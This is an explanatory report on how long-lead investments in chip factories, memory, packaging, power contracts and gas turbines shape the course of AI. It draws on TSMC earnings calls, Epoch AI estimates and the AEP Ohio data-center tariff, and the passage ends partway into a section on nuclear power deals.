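# Long-lead compute and energy commitments and the course of AI

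## What is decided years ahead, and what it would mean to fix a trajectory

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large numbers of specialized computer chips, which need buildings, cooling and a steady supply of electricity. Companies order all of these well before they can use them. A chip factory takes two to three years to build, power for a large site can take longer, and the models that developers train on the new chips come later still. Given these delays, how much of the course of AI have investors settled by the time a new system appears, and how much do the people who train, release and regulate that system still decide?

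### From chip factory to finished model

The AI supply chain begins in a *fab*, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the *accelerators* AI depends on, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own kind, the TPU. Cloud companies and AI developers buy accelerators by the hundred thousand and mount them in racks in data centers, which draw power from the grid or from on-site gas turbines. *Compute* usually means the chips together with the software and infrastructure they need, as it does in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

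Once the compute is in place, a developer can train a model. During *training*, an algorithm passes large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers and adjusts them to improve the output. The first stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. A second stage, called post-training, refines the model for particular uses. *Inference* means running the finished model, which happens every time someone sends it a request. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish *deployment*, which means using a model in a product (sometimes only inside the company that built it), from *release*, which means giving outsiders access to the model itself, through the company's servers or as a download.

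A recent leading model takes about 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train and a chatbot answer takes about 10<sup>14</sup>, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, so one training run uses about as much compute as a trillion answers. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run took less than a quarter of research and development compute. Experiments, dead ends and unreleased models took the rest.

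Lead times vary across the supply chain. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources behind AI, estimated a wait of about half a year for a large purchase of chips and four to five years for a new leading-edge chip factory.

### What one gigawatt buys

The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the average consumption of 800,000 American households. A data center's stated capacity may cover only the computing equipment or the whole site. The whole site needs 20 to 50 percent more power, mostly for cooling, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*.

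Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of data-center capacity changed a good deal during 2026. In June the investment research firm Bernstein put it at $47 billion. Bu Shuqing's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* breaks this down into about $32 billion for 3,557 racks of 72 Nvidia chips (some 256,000 chips in all) and about $15 billion for land, buildings, and electrical and cooling plant. In August, on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang spoke of a $60 billion investment per gigawatt, and the company put its own share at about $40 billion. By October Bernstein had lowered its estimate to between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the type of chip, as the finance site 金融界 reported in *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Nvidia's figure comes from a supplier describing its market to its own shareholders, so the lower estimates deserve at least as much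 weight.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes a campus in Texas where the software company Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Its eight buildings supply 824 megawatts to the computing equipment and cost an estimated $31.2 billion. That is about $38 billion per gigawatt, near the lower end of the estimates above, which are for chips one generation newer. Because chip generations differ greatly in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip from an earlier generation. The first building at Abilene holds around 50,000 newer chips, equal to 127,000 H100-equivalents, and the whole campus has just over a million H100-equivalents.

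One gigawatt is a lot for a single site, but it is a small share of the tens of gigawatts that AI drew worldwide in mid-2026. Ostrovsky calculates that AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

### Two claims about which decisions count

The claim that early investment settles the course of AI assumes that AI improves gradually and that this improvement depends on compute. If new capacity has a lead time of *L* years, the capacity in use in year *t* cannot exceed what firms had ordered by year *t* − *L*, whatever anyone decides afterward. If ability also rises steadily with capacity, an informed person could have predicted much of what a 2029 model can do from the orders placed by 2026. The model's release would come late in the process and be fairly predictable, and any single discovery would be one small step among many.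 But if one discovery could multiply what existing chips achieve, past orders would be a poor guide to what later models can do.

The best evidence for this view comes from chip factories. TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT, released in November 2022, set off a rush of spending by the big technology companies. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the present chip shortage to those budgets. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described a similar delay for new spending. He said the $52–56 billion planned for 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and a little in 2027, with most of the effect coming in 2028 and 2029. If Stratechery is right, TSMC's cautious budgets were still holding back American companies two or three years later, and those companies could not quickly fix the shortage by spending more. The link is inferred from timing, though, and Wei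 expected to get somewhat more out of existing factories in the meantime.

Buildings fit the claim less well than factories do. The largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. *L* is also the lead time of whichever input is scarce, which is not necessarily the one that takes longest to arrange. Wei said that some cloud companies had begun arranging their power five or six years earlier, so they were waiting for chips, not power.

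The rival claim is that capacity only makes outcomes possible, and that people choose among them later. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. People therefore choose twice, first in inventing the technology and again in using it. Jedlička is arguing against scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI without seriously resisting. He objects that societies interpret what is happening to them, organize, and fight back, so a trend may branch or reverse. Applied to compute, the argument emphasizes choices about research, how capacity is divided between uses, release, and law. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, and a choice of this kind determines which one follows. Jedlička does grant that physical and energy limits will almost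 certainly constrain future systems, which leaves room for a modest version of the investment claim.

Bengio and colleagues also give some support to the rival view. They note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data center investment, but still consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

The two sides disagree most directly about chips and national power. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the claim about early investment if AI advances very fast, because new fabs and power plants will arrive too late to change where the chips are. For *gradual* progress, it draws the opposite conclusion from the one above, arguing that chips and access to models will go to whoever can make the most money with them, so countries that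 adopt AI widely will gain more than countries that make the hardware. A commenter who works on chip export policy replied that supply and adoption can't be separated this way, because a country with ten times the compute can run ten times as many AI agents even if its rival has equally good models. The essay's author then accepted that export controls on chips probably matter, but called the whole question unclear. The disagreement depends mainly on how freely chips and access to them move. If they move easily, gradual progress weakens the effect of early investment on who benefits, because trade has time to redistribute them.

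### Four parts and three tests

Much of this disagreement comes from treating the course of AI as one thing. It has at least four parts, and an investment may settle one of them while leaving the others open:

- **Amount and timing:** how much compute exists in a given year.
- **Control and location:** who owns the compute, who uses it, and which country's laws apply.
- **Capability:** what AI systems can do.
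- **Development and use:** how developers build and test the systems, whether and to whom they release them, and what people do with them.

A trajectory can also be fixed to different degrees. *Path dependence* means that earlier choices make some later ones easier and others harder. *Lock-in* is the stricter case, which *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, defines as a past choice putting the alternatives effectively out of reach. The study treats data centers and their supply chains as a source of lock-in because they last a long time and are expensive to change. Whether a particular investment creates lock-in depends on three tests.

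*Does it change the outcome?* That depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is rarely nothing. If one company gives up a site and a competitor builds the same thing next door a few months later, the first company's decision barely changes the amount of compute, even if billions were at stake.

Reversing a commitment involves cancellation penalties, the value assets lose when they are put to another use, and the time needed to return to the starting point. These losses grow as construction proceeds. For this reason, Epoch AI expects investors to split a thousandfold expansion into tenfold steps and look at the returns before each new one. A plan that looks like one large commitment may therefore be a series of smaller ones, with chances to stop between them.

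A decision can be very expensive to reverse and still leave people free to change what follows from it. A finished data center stays where it is, but its owner can find a new tenant, and the tenant can run something else on the chips.

An investment fixes part of the trajectory to the extent that it changes the outcome, costs a lot to undo, and leaves little that later decisions can change. It has to do all three.

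### A campus ordered in 2026

Suppose a cloud company decides in 2026 to build a 1 GW campus in Texas and open it in 2029. It buys the land, signs for power and orders the electrical equipment straight away, but it won't order most of the accelerators until 2028. One AI developer has agreed to rent the whole site.

The decision to build the campus places the fewest constraints on development and use. Nobody in 2026 knows which model will run there, and the same accelerators can train a new model or serve an old one. The developer could hold a model back for months of safety testing, and a legislature could restrict what it may do, without any change to the buildings. But Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* puts the full annual cost of a 1 GW data center at about $8.5 billion, most of which falls due whether the machines are busy or idle. The choice therefore remains open, but whoever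 makes it is under financial pressure not to delay.

The campus affects capability by capping the number of calculations a developer can run, and the cap is high. At 30 percent of its peak speed, a site like Abilene would do the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations of a recent training run in about two days. Capability also depends heavily on how the developer uses the site for the rest of the year. A company that uses a quarter of its research compute for final training runs could make those runs four times larger without new chips if it gave up its experiments. Better methods could also get more out of each calculation. The 2026 order therefore changes what is possible in 2029, but it is a much weaker guide to what the developer will achieve.

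Location comes closest to being fixed. The buildings will stand in Texas under American law for decades, through several generations of chips. Nvidia expects a planned campus for OpenAI to go through multiple upgrades over 20 years. Control is less fixed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 GW but then sent that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. The tenant of the imaginary campus could change in the same way before 2029, and again afterward.

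The remaining question is how the decision affects the amount of compute. Cancelling in 2027 would be fairly cheap for a project of this size. Land, buildings and plant, which the company must commit to first, account for only about a third of the cost on Bernstein's June figures, and the company would not have spent all of that yet. Whether cancellation would change the world's total compute depends on what is scarce in 2028. If chips are still short, another buyer with a powered building ready will take the accelerators meant for Texas, and the total will barely change. If powered buildings are short, there will be nowhere to run those chips, and the total will fall by up to a gigawatt. In August 2026 Nvidia expected the supply of its systems to remain the bottleneck at least through its fiscal 2028, which is roughly calendar 2027. After that, much depends on fabs that TSMC and its competitors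 are already building, or have decided not to build.

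## Chip factories, memory and packaging

An accelerator that arrives at a data center in late 2028 may contain a processor from a factory that TSMC announced in October 2026. That factory will rely on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Tracing the accelerator's supply chain backwards shows who had to commit money and how early.

### One accelerator, traced backwards

The last manufacturing step, *advanced packaging*, mounts processor chips next to stacks of memory on a shared base so data can pass between them quickly. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that packaging is far simpler than making the chips and has a shorter lead time. His colleagues Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote the same month in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that the packaging shortage was easing. But in July, Wei said on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor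 Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. Chiam and colleagues had noted that TSMC plans its packaging lines around the number of wafers it expects to have, which leaves little spare packaging capacity if wafer output exceeds the plan.

The memory comes from other companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Accelerators need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which is made of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. Storing a given amount of data in HBM takes about three times as much silicon as in ordinary DRAM, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the ratio is approaching four with the 2026 generation. Memory makers are also short of *cleanroom*, the dust-free floor space that holds the machines, so they must finish new buildings before they can add much capacity. Some HBM stacks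 sit on a base chip that needs TSMC's 3-nanometer process, so memory and processors partly compete for the same wafers.

Nvidia's newest accelerator, Rubin, and Google's current TPUs both use the 3-nanometer process, one of a series of manufacturing generations, each with finer circuits than the last. A *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon that holds many chips, goes through thousands of steps over several months. In about 70 of them, a machine shines light through a patterned mask to draw one layer of the circuit. About 20 of those layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML has no competitor in EUV machines.

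A new fab can't produce these wafers at full volume right away. Many early chips are faulty, and engineers have to raise both the output and the *yield*, the share of chips that work. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that this takes one to two years, after two to three years of building. The total of three to five years is in line with Epoch AI's estimate. Installing equipment takes up a good part of that time. According to Zhang Yaqi's *台积电法说会* (2026), TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and was still moving in machines that October, with volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, more than a year after the building was finished.

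The earliest decision is the choice of manufacturing process. Wei put the time from development to high-volume production at five to seven years for A14, the generation after 2-nanometer. TSMC's 3-nanometer process entered volume production in late 2022, so the company chose the process behind the 2028 accelerator before ChatGPT was released.

Several of these steps happen at the same time. Builders put up the factory shell while ASML assembles lithography machines, memory and packaging companies extend their own plants, and Nvidia or Google finishes the chip design. Other steps must happen in order, because the machines need a finished cleanroom and nobody can improve the yield until the machines run.

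| Step | Time | Order |
|---|---|---|
| New manufacturing process, from development to high volume | 5–7 years | Includes preparing and ramping up the first fabs |
| Building a fab | 2–3 years | Alongside work on lithography machines, memory and packaging |
| Installing and testing equipment | Over a year at the second Arizona fab | After the shell |
| Raising yield and output | 1–2 years | After the first machines run |
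| Expanding ASML's own output | About 2 years (announced in July 2026 for 2028) | Alongside fab construction |
| More HBM | Depends on new cleanroom | Alongside fab construction |
| More packaging | Shorter than a fab | Alongside fab construction |

### Extending a site and starting a new one

Wei's figure of two to three years is for a new fab. TSMC can get more wafers sooner by increasing output from existing lines and converting older equipment. Chiam and colleagues expected the 3-nanometer lines to run above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because TSMC was moving some process steps to other fabs. In Taiwan, TSMC is also switching 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work. Both methods add wafers without a new building, but only until the older lines have no more capacity to spare.

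In October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometer fab next to its large existing cluster in Tainan. It plans to start volume production there in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, which is well below Wei's usual figure. Some preparation may have preceded the announcement, and full output will take longer.

TSMC's expansion abroad is slower and much less definite. In July, the company raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $265 billion. Analysts twice asked for a schedule, and both times Wei said it would depend on the market and customers. By October, TSMC had also sent a team to assess sites in Texas. The $100 billion is a larger sum than the Tainan investment but a weaker guide to future supply, because only the Tainan fab has a production date.

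TSMC normally stopped adding capacity to a process once it had reached its target, but it is departing from that practice with its new 3-nanometer fabs. Its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, as Park Ji-eun's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (2026) reports from the October earnings call.

### What the suppliers plan to spend

A few management teams make most of these decisions. TSMC asks its customers, and the cloud companies they supply, how many chips they will want, then makes its own lower estimate. Wei explained the lower estimate in July. He said he believes each customer tells the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because chief executives are paid to be ambitious. TSMC also checks on data center buildings, racks and power supplies to make sure its chips won't end up in a warehouse.

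In July, TSMC raised its 2026 budget to $60–64 billion, from the $52–56 billion it set in January. It spent $101 billion in the previous three years combined. Between 70 and 80 percent of the 2026 budget goes to advanced processes, and 10 to 20 percent to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Wei named higher equipment prices as one of the two reasons for the increase, so not all of it will buy extra capacity.

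In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left its capital spending budget unchanged, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports. TSMC declined to give a capital spending figure for 2027, for which analysts expected about $75 billion on average and UBS expected $90 billion. TSMC plans to more than double its yearly 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, but it expects supply to be even tighter that year than in 2026. Wei would not predict whether the gap between supply and demand would then widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their requests while TSMC builds, according to Zheng Xutong's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

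Memory makers can sell the same silicon as HBM or as ordinary DRAM. HBM used to be clearly more profitable, but the shortage raised the price of ordinary DRAM until its margins matched or passed those on HBM, which sells at prices fixed in earlier contracts. Chiam and colleagues conclude that accelerator companies will probably have to pay more for extra HBM, most visibly in the contracts for 2027. Nvidia was already negotiating three-year deals with memory suppliers in March, according to Patel.

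If shipments of phones and computers fell by a quarter, the memory wafers freed up could meet only about a quarter of 2026 demand for HBM. The unused DRAM would equal nearly 80 percent of that demand in bits, but HBM needs three times as much silicon per bit. Chiam and colleagues expect shipments to fall by less, 10 to 15 percent, and think memory makers have already planned for it.

Patel estimates that ASML will make about 70 EUV machines in 2026, 80 in 2027, and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expand aggressively. Each machine costs $300–400 million and has four main components, including a light source from San Diego and optics from the German company Zeiss. The suppliers have complicated supply chains of their own and have lived through several booms and busts, and Patel says that few of them believe the AI industry's forecasts. His estimate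 may be too low. In mid-July, ASML announced that it would expand EUV capacity for 2028, according to an analyst on TSMC's call the next day. TSMC said on that call that it foresaw no bottleneck in its own expansion, but by October it described equipment supply as tight.

### Who pays for an empty factory

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that TSMC's caution slows the whole AI industry. Almost all of a chip manufacturer's costs come from its factories and machines. If orders fall, it still has to write off those costs, and the spare capacity drives down prices for years. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January that he was "very nervous" about the spending and that carelessness would mean "a big disaster" for the company. Thompson considers this caution entirely rational, but he thinks it has passed TSMC's risk on to its customers, who lose potential revenue if TSMC builds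 too little to make the chips they need.

A simple calculation shows why the two sides want different amounts. Let *p* be the chance that demand holds up, *G* what TSMC gains from an extra fab if it does, and *L* what TSMC loses if it doesn't. Building pays when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If *G* and *L* are both $10 billion, TSMC should build only if it thinks strong demand is more likely than not. If its customers would earn $100 billion from the extra chips and lose nothing if the fab stood empty, they would want TSMC to build even if *p* were 10 percent. These numbers are invented, but any supplier that bears the whole loss and receives only part of the gain has a reason to build less than its customers ask for.

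They also suggest that if customers guaranteed $8 billion of the possible loss, TSMC would need only a 17 percent chance of strong demand to justify investing. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the researcher Romeo Dean, makes a similar argument. TSMC had spent about $30 billion a year on factories over five years, and Nvidia used roughly a fifth of its capacity, so about $6 billion a year of factory spending supported some $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. Patel and Dean argue that with margins like that, Nvidia could pay for an entire new generation of factories, and cloud companies could offer other suppliers enough profit in two years to cover the risk of a later slump.

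Buyers already do some of this. According to Dylan Patel, Nvidia signed orders it can't cancel, and may have paid deposits, long before Google or Amazon did. This gave Nvidia priority over other buyers, but there is less evidence that it has made supply grow faster. When Google asked TSMC for more chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026 because it lacked the factory capacity to make more. Wei has also refused to raise prices four- or fivefold, so much of the profit from scarce chips goes to Nvidia and others further down the supply chain.

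TSMC doesn't need its customers' cash, since it held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026. A prepayment would help mainly by moving the risk of an empty fab to someone else. A collapse in AI demand that left a fab empty would also hurt the companies guaranteeing payment, so TSMC would have to get the money in advance or accept promises only from customers with large businesses outside AI.

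Thompson doubts that pleading with TSMC will achieve much and thinks only competition from Samsung or Intel would make it build faster. TSMC's statements during 2026 give this some support. In April Wei said TSMC planned capacity around customers' demand, not around competitors. In July he said TSMC always considers the competition. By October he was promising to leave no business to others and discussing Terafab, a chip factory project started by Elon Musk's Tesla and SpaceX. TSMC might use some of Terafab's capacity, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to run the plant.

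When Thompson wrote, TSMC planned to raise its spending by about 32 percent in 2026, but its July budget implies a rise of about 51 percent. His account of the present shortage still looks right, but TSMC's caution explains less about supply after 2028, when the fabs it is now paying for start to produce in volume. Until then, competitors and prepayments can do little to relieve the shortage of finished cleanroom space.

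### From monthly wafers to gigawatts

Imagine a new fab that produces 20,000 3-nanometer wafers a month at full output, all of them for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 20,000 a month | 240,000 a year |
| Accelerators | 6.4 working accelerators per wafer | 128,000 a month, or 1.5 million a year |
| Power | 256,000 accelerators per gigawatt | 0.5 GW a month, or 6 GW a year |

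The first assumption, 20,000, is a convenient round number. The second comes from Chiam and colleagues, who estimated that a quarter of the year's 437,000 smartphone wafers could yield about 700,000 Rubins. That is about 6.4 Rubins per wafer, which the example treats as the number left after faulty chips are discarded. The third is Bernstein's June figure, which works out at 3.9 kilowatts per accelerator, including a share of the power for everything around it.

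Patel separately estimates that a gigawatt requires 55,000 three-nanometer wafers, which would reduce the capacity the fab could support each year to 4.4 GW. The difference may come from the processors and networking chips that Nvidia also makes on three-nanometer wafers. The fab would supply less at first. If it averaged half of its full output in the first year, it would support between 2.2 and 3 GW under the two estimates.

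These wafers are also useless without the other parts. By Patel's figures, each gigawatt needs 170,000 DRAM wafers, so 4.4 GW would need about 62,000 a month, three times the output of the imaginary fab. Each gigawatt also requires about two million passes through an EUV machine, including 1.1 million for the 3-nanometer wafers (55,000 wafers with 20 layers each). A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year, so each gigawatt needs roughly three and a half machines, and 4.4 GW needs 15. Those machines would cost about $5 billion. The data centers that depend on them would cost about $220 billion, at Patel's $50 billion per gigawatt.

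The same method gives an upper limit for the world. Patel expects about 700 EUV machines to be in use by 2030, enough for 200 GW of new accelerators a year if the machines were used for nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of adding a gigawatt a week, which would take about a quarter of those machines. Patel still expects ASML's supply of machines to become the tightest limit by 2028 or 2029. For that to happen, several companies would have to want chips on Altman's scale, and the fabs, memory and buildings would have to keep up.

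### What can still change late

Once a fab is running, TSMC can still change which customers get its wafers. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips will take just under 60 percent of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, as phone makers move to newer processes or go without. If phone makers gave up a quarter of their 2026 wafers, TSMC could make 700,000 more Rubin chips for Nvidia, enough to fill about 2.7 GW of data center capacity, provided Nvidia could also find the memory and packaging. TSMC could instead use the same wafers to make about 1.5 million Google TPUs.

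TSMC says it doesn't favor any customer. Patel thinks TSMC prefers to give wafers to makers of ordinary processors, whose market it considers steadier than the one for accelerators, and that Nvidia is the exception because it ordered early. Wei confirmed in July that TSMC works with customers to balance the different types of chip.

Ownership can change even later. Google agreed to sell Anthropic about a million TPUs in 2025, before Google's own demand surged. Patel, who pieced together his account from supply chain data, says that Anthropic saw the shortage coming first and that people at Google DeepMind were appalled by the sale. Packaging can also move, as when Nvidia turned to an outside company, Amkor, to package chips for China when it expected export licenses.

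TSMC can switch wafers only between chips that already work on the same process. A customer with a new design, or one moving to another manufacturer, first has to test the design and prepare capacity, which Wei says takes about five years.

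## Turbines, grid connections and power contracts

A developer can power a gigawatt data center in five main ways. Rented gas units can start soonest, solar panels with batteries take about two years, and a new nuclear plant takes more than ten. The options also differ in how much money the developer risks before any electricity arrives.

| Route | Wait | Paid before power arrives | Working life |
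|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 2.5 to 7 years in large US hubs | Study fee, collateral, liability for construction costs | Several decades |
| New gas plant | About 4 years with an early turbine slot; new slots are for 2031 | Often 20–25% of the turbine contract, then construction | 30 years or more |
| Small on-site gas units | Shortest for rented units | Rent, or the price of the units | Decades, with overhauls |
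| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | Nearly the whole cost | 25 years for panels, about 13 for batteries |
| Nuclear plant | About 3 years for a restart, over 10 for a new one | Mostly the plant owner's money | 60 years or more |

### Waiting for the grid

To connect to the grid, a developer secures a site and asks the local utility to study whether the lines can carry the extra load. The utility and the regional grid operator then design the connection, and both sides sign an agreement. Crews build or reinforce substations and lines, and engineers test everything before full power flows. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts the construction of a data center at 18 to 36 months and the work on the grid at 5 to 10 years. It puts the total wait, from planning to connection, at two and a half years in Dallas, five in Atlanta, seven in Virginia, and ten in Amsterdam and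 Tokyo.

Equipment accounts for part of the delay. Every large site needs transformers, which step the voltage down from the transmission lines. Average lead times for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Song and colleagues cite. Manufacturers are expanding slowly. Prolec GE is spending $150 million to double a North Carolina factory's output of medium power transformers to 420 a year, and Industrial Info Resources says production could begin in 2028.

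Speculative applications also lengthen the queue. Grid operators traditionally served whoever applied first, so developers rushed to apply for projects they might never build. The total gigawatts requested is therefore a poor guide to how many data centers will exist. In 2025 the United Kingdom began giving priority to projects that are ready to go ahead, and Texas did the same in 2026.

Developers can sometimes connect sooner by accepting a connection that doesn't guarantee full power at all times. A conventional connection has to deliver full power in the worst hour of the year, even if the lines have room to spare in nearly all the others. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, simulated three data centers on a standard test grid for every hour of a year. When the operators could postpone non-urgent jobs and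 move requests between sites, the grid could carry 6,232 megawatts of data centers instead of 4,635, a gain of 34 percent without any new lines. Postponing jobs alone added 21 percent. A real grid may have less room than this test network, and a data center's owner can't always make tenants postpone their work. Still, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, has proposed a program that would let large users connect before grid upgrades are complete, at the risk of having to cut back when power is short.

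### A minimum bill in Ohio

If a utility builds lines for a data center that never opens, its other customers may have to pay for them. AEP Ohio, which serves Columbus and much of the state, has a tariff to prevent this. The state regulator adopted the terms in July 2025 and presented them as protection for households and other businesses (PUCO, 2025).

AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new sites of 25 megawatts or more. The developer of a 1-gigawatt campus first pays $100,000 for a study, then has 60 days to sign two documents. One commits it to repaying all of AEP Ohio's construction costs if it cancels the project or delays it by more than 12 months. The other is the supply contract, which covers a build-up period of up to four years, then eight more years.

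During the build-up, the campus must commit to at least 50, 65, 80 and then 90 percent of its full capacity. After that, it pays for at least 850 megawatts every month, 85 percent of its contracted capacity, even if every machine is off. The previous tariff set the minimum at 65 percent, according to the law firm Vorys. Unless the developer has both strong credit ratings and plenty of cash, it must also provide collateral or a guarantee equal to half of the minimum charges for the whole term.

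The developer can leave early by paying an exit fee of 36 months of minimum charges, but only from five years after the build-up ends. With a four-year build-up, the earliest exit comes after year nine of a twelve-year contract, when three years remain, so the fee equals the minimum charges for staying to the end. Transferring capacity to another data center is more useful. AEP Ohio may let a customer transfer up to 25 percent of its capacity, which ends the customer's obligations for that part, as long as the transfer leaves no costs for other customers. The recipient may cover expenses but can't pay for the capacity itself, which makes it harder to profit from hoarding connections.

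These charges mainly cover the wires. Customers in Ohio buy the electricity itself from competing suppliers or from a default supply that AEP Ohio arranges. In August 2026 the regulator also tightened the rules for the default supply. Data centers must now give 180 days' notice before they return to it, and AEP Ohio will buy their power in separate auctions, according to The VW independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026).

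The contract is long and hard to leave, but its charges are modest compared with the cost of AI chips. At an assumed rate of $10 per kilowatt per month, the 1 GW campus would owe at least $102 million a year and would pay $306 million to leave. Epoch AI estimates that such a data center costs $8.5 billion a year in total. These contract charges should discourage speculative requests, but they are unlikely to keep a company in a project it no longer needs.

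The Ohio Manufacturers' Association opposed the tariff, objecting in *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) that neither the utility nor the regulator had published an analysis to support it. The association's expert witness testified that the tariff could cost customers several billion dollars. Part of the dispute is whether the demand is real, and Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* describes critics who doubt the forecasts for the state. Minimum charges protect other customers if a data center leaves, but they may also encourage a utility to build more, since utilities earn a regulated return on what they build.

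American Electric Power, the parent company of AEP Ohio, reported in October 2026 that its contracts with large users had grown by 22 percent to 84 GW, mainly because of one 10.4 GW data center in Ohio. It also raised its five-year investment plan by 30 percent to $100 billion (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). These contracts alone are close to the 100 GW that Ostrovsky's trend implies for all US AI data centers by 2030. Either the trend is too low, or much of the contracted capacity will arrive after 2030 or not at all.

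### Turbines with a five-year queue

A developer can avoid the grid by building a gas plant. The plant needs land, a pipeline connection, an air-pollution permit, a construction contractor and a turbine. Building takes about three and a half years, and getting the turbine now often takes longer.

GE Vernova had 116 GW of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, up from 100 GW three months earlier, and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Jaffe (2026) gives backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi executive put delivery times at five years and named AI as one cause, alongside countries' worries about energy security and the need to back up wind and solar power.

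Only part of GE Vernova's 116 GW is firm. The total consists of 53 GW of orders and 63 GW of *slot reservations*, which hold a place in the factory's schedule (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026). Chief executive Scott Strazik told investors that customers have often paid a deposit of 20 to 25 percent of the turbine contract before they hire a builder or settle their fuel supply (GE Vernova, 2026). Maxim Power, a Canadian electricity producer, agreed to a nonrefundable deposit in 2026 and will negotiate the turbine's price later (Root, *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030*). A reservation of this kind firmly commits the customer only to the deposit.

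GE Vernova expected to reach an output of 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026 and plans 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it meets those targets, it will clear its mid-2026 backlog around the end of 2030. It priced its orders in the first half of 2026 more than 20 percent above those of late 2025 (GE Vernova, 2026). In November, Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* pointed to some slowing in orders.

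Developers can get around this queue with smaller machines. Reciprocating engines work like enormous truck engines, and *aeroderivative* turbines are aircraft engines adapted to drive a generator. Developers can buy or rent dozens of them, starting with a few and adding more as the data center grows. They still need gas and a permit, but they don't have to wait for a utility's study. OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus in Texas, for example, was designed with its own gas plant. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative units in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 52 heavy turbines.

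Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, estimate that electricity from small aeroderivative plants of 10 to 20 megawatts costs $0.25 to $0.30 per kilowatt-hour, well above the cost from a large gas plant. They also warn that the stock of rental turbines will run out if construction continues. However, an owner can move small units to another site once a grid connection arrives, so they are the easiest of these investments to undo.

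### Nuclear plants and the 20-year contract

In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The owner, Constellation, had shut it down in 2019 because it was losing money, and has since renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center.

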